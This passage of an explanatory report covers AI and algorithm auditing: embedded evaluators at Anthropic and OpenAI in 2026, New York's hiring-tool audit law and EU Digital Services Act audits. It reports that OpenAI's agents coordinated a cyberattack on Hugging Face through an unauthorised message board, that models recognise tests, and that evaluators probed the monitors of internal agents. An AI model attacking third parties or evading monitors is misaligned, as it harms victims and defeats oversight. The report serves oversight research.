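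Employers can also influence audits in less dramatic ways. Raji and colleagues write that internal auditors sometimes concentrate on easily measured problems. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of focusing on narrow questions of fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether a product works. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Companies can also end internal scrutiny by closing a team, as Twitter largely did with its machine-learning ethics team.

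### What outsiders gain from striking findings

Uninvited auditors don't need the developer's goodwill, but they may benefit from making the developer look bad. Academics need publications, journalists need readers and campaign groups need donors. All of them are likely to get more attention for showing that a famous product discriminates than for showing that it doesn't.

This can distort the published evidence even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the hiring program from the earlier example shortlists 10% of men and 8% of women, and each audit team uses 800 invented profiles per group. The measured gap will vary by chance from team to team, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A result is statistically significant only if the measured gap is at least 2.8 points, which will happen in about 29% of audits. If only those teams publish, every published gap will be at least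 40% larger than the true gap of 2 points.

Developers can create the opposite distortion by controlling which insider reviews become public. A comparison of published external and cooperative audits may therefore show a larger difference than the auditors actually found.

External auditors' mistakes are often easier to expose than embedded auditors' mistakes, because the developer has the data and a strong motive to check their work. Other outsiders can also repeat a test on a public product, as long as it hasn't changed. Few people can repeat an embedded audit without the developer's permission, so it's a good idea to arrange an independent check before the auditors leave.

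Auditors can reduce the temptation to select striking results by registering their plans and promising to publish whatever they find. But a developer who sees the plan can prepare for the audit. Auditors could avoid this by giving the plan to a trusted third party and publishing it only after collecting the data.

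## What have evaluators embedded in AI companies been able to do?

In 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They stress-tested the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents, investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, and estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. They learned things nobody could have learned from the public products. But the companies decided what the evaluators could see, and readers can check only part of what the evaluators reported. In early December, several longer assessments at OpenAI were just beginning.

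### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release by sending it prompts through an external interface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of this approach.

A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or may never release it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Evaluators who tested only OpenAI's finished products would not have come across it.

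Second, the danger depends on the company's safeguards as well as on the model. Suppose a company runs a program that monitors its AI agents for harmful actions. The program covers 80% of the agents' work and flags 90% of the harmful actions it covers, and staff properly review 75% of the flags. The company then catches

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.75 = 54\%$$

of harmful actions. Someone who tests the model from outside might learn how often it attempts such actions, but would learn none of these three numbers. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, want embedded evaluators to examine all three.

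The third limit is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Embedded evaluators can partly get around this by reading records of what a model did in the company's everyday work. They can also compare checkpoints, the versions of a model that a company saves during training, to see when a behaviour first appeared.

Working on site also makes it easier to follow up a surprising result, because the person who can explain it may be nearby. On-site work lets the developer keep its secrets on its own machines. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer might still prefer evaluators to work on company computers. But people in an office come across confidential material by accident. Charnock and colleagues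 suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and restricting what they can take off site.

### The first monitoring reviews

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI.

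Both reviews found previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI has since reported fixing all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes when Reuters published *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. If METR repeats some of the earlier tests, the assessment could serve as a re-audit. An embedded evaluator is well placed to do a re-audit because outsiders can't see an internal monitoring system before or after a fix.

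### Six days at OpenAI

The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to reconstruct it afterwards from evidence held by OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood Research's chief scientist. They studied how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days.

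Wijk and colleagues published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July.

The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They could study what the agents had done and written, but they couldn't rerun the same situation with one instruction changed to see whether the model behaved differently. This made it much harder to establish why the agents acted as they did. There was also far more material than three people could read in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

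Six days is very little time. Three people working eight-hour days on site would have had 144 person-hours in that time. In the UK experiment on models that hide their abilities, the auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged three.

The terms, as stated, were fairly good. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes the evaluators' statement that they took no payment from OpenAI for the work. They also stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI said the assessment informed its own analysis, and that it had hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Readers therefore got a second interpretation of the incident, though the evaluators depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence.

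### Disputing a company's safety argument

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models, judging whether the evidence supported the conclusions. The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) also saw the unredacted text of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in March 2026 it published reviews of the report's 11 February and 3 March versions.

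METR explains its method in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For each major claim, METR asks whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning holds up, and whether METR agrees with the claim. Separating the last two questions lets a reviewer point out when a company is right for bad reasons.

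In May, METR (2026) published its first review of the section of Anthropic's report that dealt with the risks of automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Finally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

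The review changed what readers could reasonably conclude from Anthropic's argument, because they couldn't have known from the company's report alone that a reviewer with access to private evidence found the survey so weak. But readers couldn't fully check METR's review either, because it relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR had received some of this evidence through other projects, and it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

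METR gave Anthropic's August 2026 report a more favourable verdict on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

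By then METR had much more information. Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data, as part of a study of the acceleration that METR thought the February report had neglected. In October METR had also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most substantial published result so far from evaluators with inside access. It is also the clearest example of the limits on what they can publish.

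METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

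METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because the data understate Anthropic's earlier abilities, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the old rate, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

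METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This doesn't mean that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, the acceleration is 1, and AI contributes 0.8 of it. Without that contribution, progress would be running at 1.2 times the old rate. If the true new rate is only 1.4 and the same share holds, AI adds just 0.32. (These sums treat the causes as additive, which is a simplification.)

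*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of its evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be different on messier work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than what METR measured.

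An outsider could have compared the benchmark scores of released models, but METR needed internal data and interviews to estimate AI's share, and those are much harder for anyone else to check. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

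That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to its competitors, and the public might not want them to have it either. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another group of experts might have reached a different estimate from the same material, so readers lose more by trusting someone else's reading than they would if the evidence were clear.

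METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

### Pledges in September, agreements in the autumn

In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not others did the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

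On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team such access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive material. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

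OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different job.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two companies had earlier worked together on training models not to act covertly. The team will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, and access to researchers who can explain them.

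The format follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute developers' safety claims. This should produce clearer findings than a general inspection, because everyone knows in advance what would count against a claim. As with the pymetrics audit, though, an important problem might fall outside what the two sides agreed to examine.

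METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, monitoring data, and records of the model's attempts at tasks. It sets its own priorities within those limits, so it can look for failures that OpenAI hadn't thought to test for, but only in that run.

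Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, will analyse models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish findings.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, a large number of transcripts and documents on OpenAI's case that its models are safe. Transluce says this is not employee-like access. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

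| Assessment | Team | Time | What the evaluators can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor and secure internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published in August | Three people | Six days on site | Evidence of the agents' behaviour, but no queries to the model |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, published in October | Two people | Three weeks | The internal monitoring system |
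| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff | 11 weeks | Internal data and interviews, but not unrestricted access to systems |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | Meant to be ongoing | Internal tools, with access close to an employee's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people | Four months | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
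| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Staff approved by OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and documents |

The assessments have grown quickly. Apollo's team will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI if it works full-time, compared with less than one person-month for the March pilot at Anthropic.

### Who decides what the public reads

On 18 September, between the pledges and the agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum published its five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Joy Buolamwini, co-author of Gender Shades, and staff of METR and Transluce. The signatories want companies to use independent evaluators, bring in several organisations with different expertise, allow openness about methods and findings, protect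 evaluators from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees.

The agreements' redaction terms fall short of these conditions. The signatories would limit how long the redaction process can take and allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. But in the acceleration study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Its agreement with Apollo bars redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI can still ask for the removal of confidential evidence behind a conclusion.

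The evaluators' main protection is their right to discuss the redactions. METR can disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Apollo and Transluce can also explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Without such rights, a company could delete the evidence for an unwelcome finding and leave a report that looked poorly argued. Readers can learn from these disclosures that something important is missing, but they can't tell whether it would have changed their minds.

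Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of those. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, it could report the problem to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings, but couldn't include it in the public report. This makes embedded evaluation much less useful to the public, since outsiders can already test released models to some extent.

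Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a team had rerun a safety test until the model passed, the evaluator could look for the earlier runs in the test records and publish what they showed. If the records no longer existed and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

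A rule like this is sensible, because employees can be mistaken and a report that repeats office rumours would deserve little trust. But it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm claims that may embarrass it. The rule will do most harm where the only evidence is what people remember, such as why a manager ignored a warning.

Payment looks like less of a problem. METR took no payment for the August investigation or the acceleration study, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The Forum's signatories would allow some payment, as long as it doesn't depend on the findings and the evaluator has no other significant business with the company. But unpaid evaluators need other funding. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which smaller evaluators may struggle to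 match.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period typically restricts where someone can work for a while after an assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest using one to keep evaluators from joining a competitor, which protects the developer's secrets. Keeping evaluators from joining the company they assessed also protects their independence, because an evaluator hoping for a job there has a reason to be lenient. Long periods could discourage people from doing this work, though.

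When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first approaches its contact at the company, and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. This comes fairly close to the Forum's demand for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards. The committee can learn of a problem that the public report leaves out, but this doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it.

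### How the arrangements compare with GovAI's proposals

Charnock and colleagues organise the choices into seven questions. Their recommendations are more demanding than most of the agreements so far.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | OpenAI's November agreements focus on alignment and monitoring |
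| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with comparable employees | Selected models, records and staff at OpenAI; employee-like access for METR at Anthropic |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six days to four months where the length is fixed; METR's current work at Anthropic is meant to be ongoing |
| When do they come? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Mostly scheduled pilots; one investigation after an incident |
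| What are the terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Terms differ from one assessment to the next |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two planned reports from Apollo and one from Transluce |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government | Executives and a board committee, for Transluce |

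Continuous access may matter most for corrections. An evaluator who stays can report a fault, wait for the fix and test it, while one who leaves after a few weeks may have to take the company's word that the fix worked. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish a reply listing which recommendations it will adopt, and then to report regularly on its progress.

They would also shift the burden of justifying decisions about access to the developer. Evaluators would get any additional information they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides on each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI may be more careful about refusing requests if its refusals might look unreasonable in print.

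Giving several organisations continuous access would take a lot of staff time, and each additional evaluator adds to the risk of a leak. A small developer would find this harder to manage than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

### What the critics object to

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly complain that it isn't what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" and argued that auditors need real employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he is hardly neutral, but he knows better than most people what an outside investigator needs from the company.

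Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected more specifically that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

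These restrictions probably matter more than limits on the number of models. Evaluators can only ask for documents they know exist, and the academics who worked with Meta on its 2020 election research had the same difficulty. An employee with a serious concern may also decide not to raise it if the company will hear about the conversation first.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. The industry hasn't agreed on any, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and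 Transluce plans to document its own working conditions using a standard from the same group.

Mowshowitz thinks all four organisations are good choices and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, and he worries this is a sign that the company is retreating from that promise. He hopes the pilots are a step towards full access.

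He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. According to a news report he cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The Forum's conditions exclude evaluators that an AI company owns, but don't cover those it might want to buy. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence, but its work is probably better understood as help for OpenAI's researchers than as an independent check on them.

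Other critics doubt that METR's work is independent. One commenter on the LessWrong post of the *Brief independent investigation* argued that no other industry would call the August report independent. OpenAI could redact content, end the arrangement, refuse future access or stop providing free use of its models if it disliked what the evaluators wrote.

The published terms partly address concerns about the evaluators' independence. The evaluators took no payment, and they stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted. METR has also criticised companies it depends on for access, as when it rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report. But evaluators still depend on companies for future access, even with a promise of editorial control, so they could publish some criticism and soften the rest.

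Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Embedded evaluators have loosened that control somewhat, but only at companies that let them in. METR, for example, was able to publish an estimate that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

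## What do laws and official agreements require?

The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic work under voluntary contracts, which the companies can decline to renew. A law can require audits and specify what auditors see and what the public learns. Existing rules do only some of this. Most let the audited company choose its own auditor, and few require a particular response to a bad result.

### New York's ratio test

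In July 2023, New York City became the first place to enforce a requirement for independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using it.

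The employer or the tool's vendor can choose and pay the auditor, as industrial plants did under Gujarat's original system. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool.

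The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The city's rules include an invented example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. The auditor must also compare racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of race and sex. The lowest ratio in the example is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selects 7 of 17. One more selection would raise that ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, so the smallest groups get either an unreliable ratio or none.

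Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median, which can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose the hiring program from the earlier example scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

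Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 audits published under the law and listed this kind of mismatch and missing data among the audits' main weaknesses. Auditors have to leave out people who didn't state their race or sex, and report only how many there were. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.84, and another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule. The researchers who studied American tax audits used names and neighbourhoods to estimate missing information, but the city doesn't let auditors make such estimates.

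Auditors can also pool data from several employers, even if those employers used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did with pymetrics.

This law lets the employer keep using the tool whatever the ratios are. It sets no minimum ratio, and the department's guide confirms that it "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply.

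It also places its duties on employers, not vendors. Most employers that use these tools lease them, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), and typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. The vendor could fix a biased tool, but this law does not require it to.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

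About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program, and only one might need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is breaking the law.

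An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. Publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination claim, while an outsider would have trouble proving that an unpublished audit should have been public. This may partly explain why the published results look so good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8.

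Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city has no central collection. By November 2024 they had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Yearly audits could have served as re-audits, but some employers and auditors replaced each old report with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could still see the earlier results.

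In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

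The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including with the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. All of these companies had published something, so the count doesn't include employers that ignored the law altogether.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It isn't clear whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the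 law gives it no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and staff, and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated tools they use in hiring. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. One violation a day for a year could cost as much as $546,500. However, this law does not penalize an employer for leaving its practices unchanged after publishing an audit that shows a large disparity.

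### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children or elections. There are about 25 such services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. ChatGPT recently joined the list as a search engine.

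Article 37 requires each platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises, which makes it an appointed monitor, although the platform chooses it. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Article 37 also limits the other services an auditor can sell the platform before and after the audit.

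A platform that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe any alternative measures. It must then publish the audit report and its response. It can remove confidential material from the public versions, but regulators receive the full versions.

According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors reached negative conclusions about 18 of the 19 services in the first round of audits, in 2024, with Wikipedia the only exception. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that had published reports received negative opinions. The pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments.

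These results are less damning than they seem, because an audit covers dozens of duties and failing one is enough for a negative overall opinion. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, content moderation received the most negative opinions in the second round, especially for how platforms handled users' complaints, reports from approved experts, and people who misuse the service.

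Auditors were much gentler on systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), published by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed all 19 first-round reports. Most opinions on systemic risk were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones. The auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A platform could pass such a check even if its countermeasures didn't work.

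The auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for four services that the European Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) calls such gaps illegitimate. It also criticises the auditors for testing little and being reluctant to judge recommender systems.

The auditors also applied different standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a rule about labelling influencers' paid posts. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the rule differently and some checked it more rigorously than others. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

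These results differ from those in Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by the plants passed nearly all of them. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, yet nearly every platform has failed its audit, so payment by the client evidently doesn't prevent negative findings. It might still make auditors cautious about systemic risk, where a negative opinion would be more embarrassing and easier to dispute. But the lack of a clear standard could also explain their caution, and we can't separate the two explanations using the published reports.

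### How platforms have responded

The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Meta said it had fully integrated the guidelines, and Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including criminals recruiting children. The guidelines seem to have given companies a clearer standard than the Act alone.

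Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI Consulting, the auditor Pornhub hired, rejected this reasoning. It rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but had no power to make it change.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and has fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. An audit could give the Commission evidence for such a case, but a negative audit opinion doesn't automatically lead to a penalty.

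### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the same Act is meant for researchers the platform did not choose. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data, such as posts. For restricted data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then send the platform a formal request on their behalf.

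Results on the first route depend heavily on the platform. In March 2026, Bruns reported that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. The Commission fined X in 2025 partly because its terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. The Act can therefore give some outsiders protection from platforms' terms that they otherwise lack.

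The second route, which opened in late October 2025, could reveal much more. Researchers might ask for the results of a platform's own experiments on its users, or for records of how it classifies posts. The Act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it to prevent a request for it.

In September 2025 the Irish regulator, which is responsible for most of the large platforms, surveyed people who might apply through this route. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 requests in the first year. But the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable data access vetted researchers* (2026) reports that by 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received only 49 applications and were still assessing them. In September 2026, nearly 11 months after the route opened, Weller said that regulators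 hadn't approved any.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. The regulator wasn't satisfied with the team's evidence that its members qualified as vetted researchers, were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in an earlier pilot that covered these procedures, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the rejection.

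Applicants for data must belong to a research organisation, study a systemic risk and show that they can't get the data another way. They also need a data-protection assessment and recognised security standards. They have to apply separately for each platform, which would make it hard to compare, say, how five platforms treat the same kind of post. Journalists and campaign groups, who carried out some of the most influential external audits, often won't qualify.

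Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but according to Weller these have been superficial so far.

The process may continue after the regulator approves a request. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that a platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, go to mediation, or challenge the researcher's entitlement to any data. Some delay is reasonable because the data may include private information about millions of people, but a researcher on a two-year grant could spend much of that time waiting.

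### Rules for the most capable AI models

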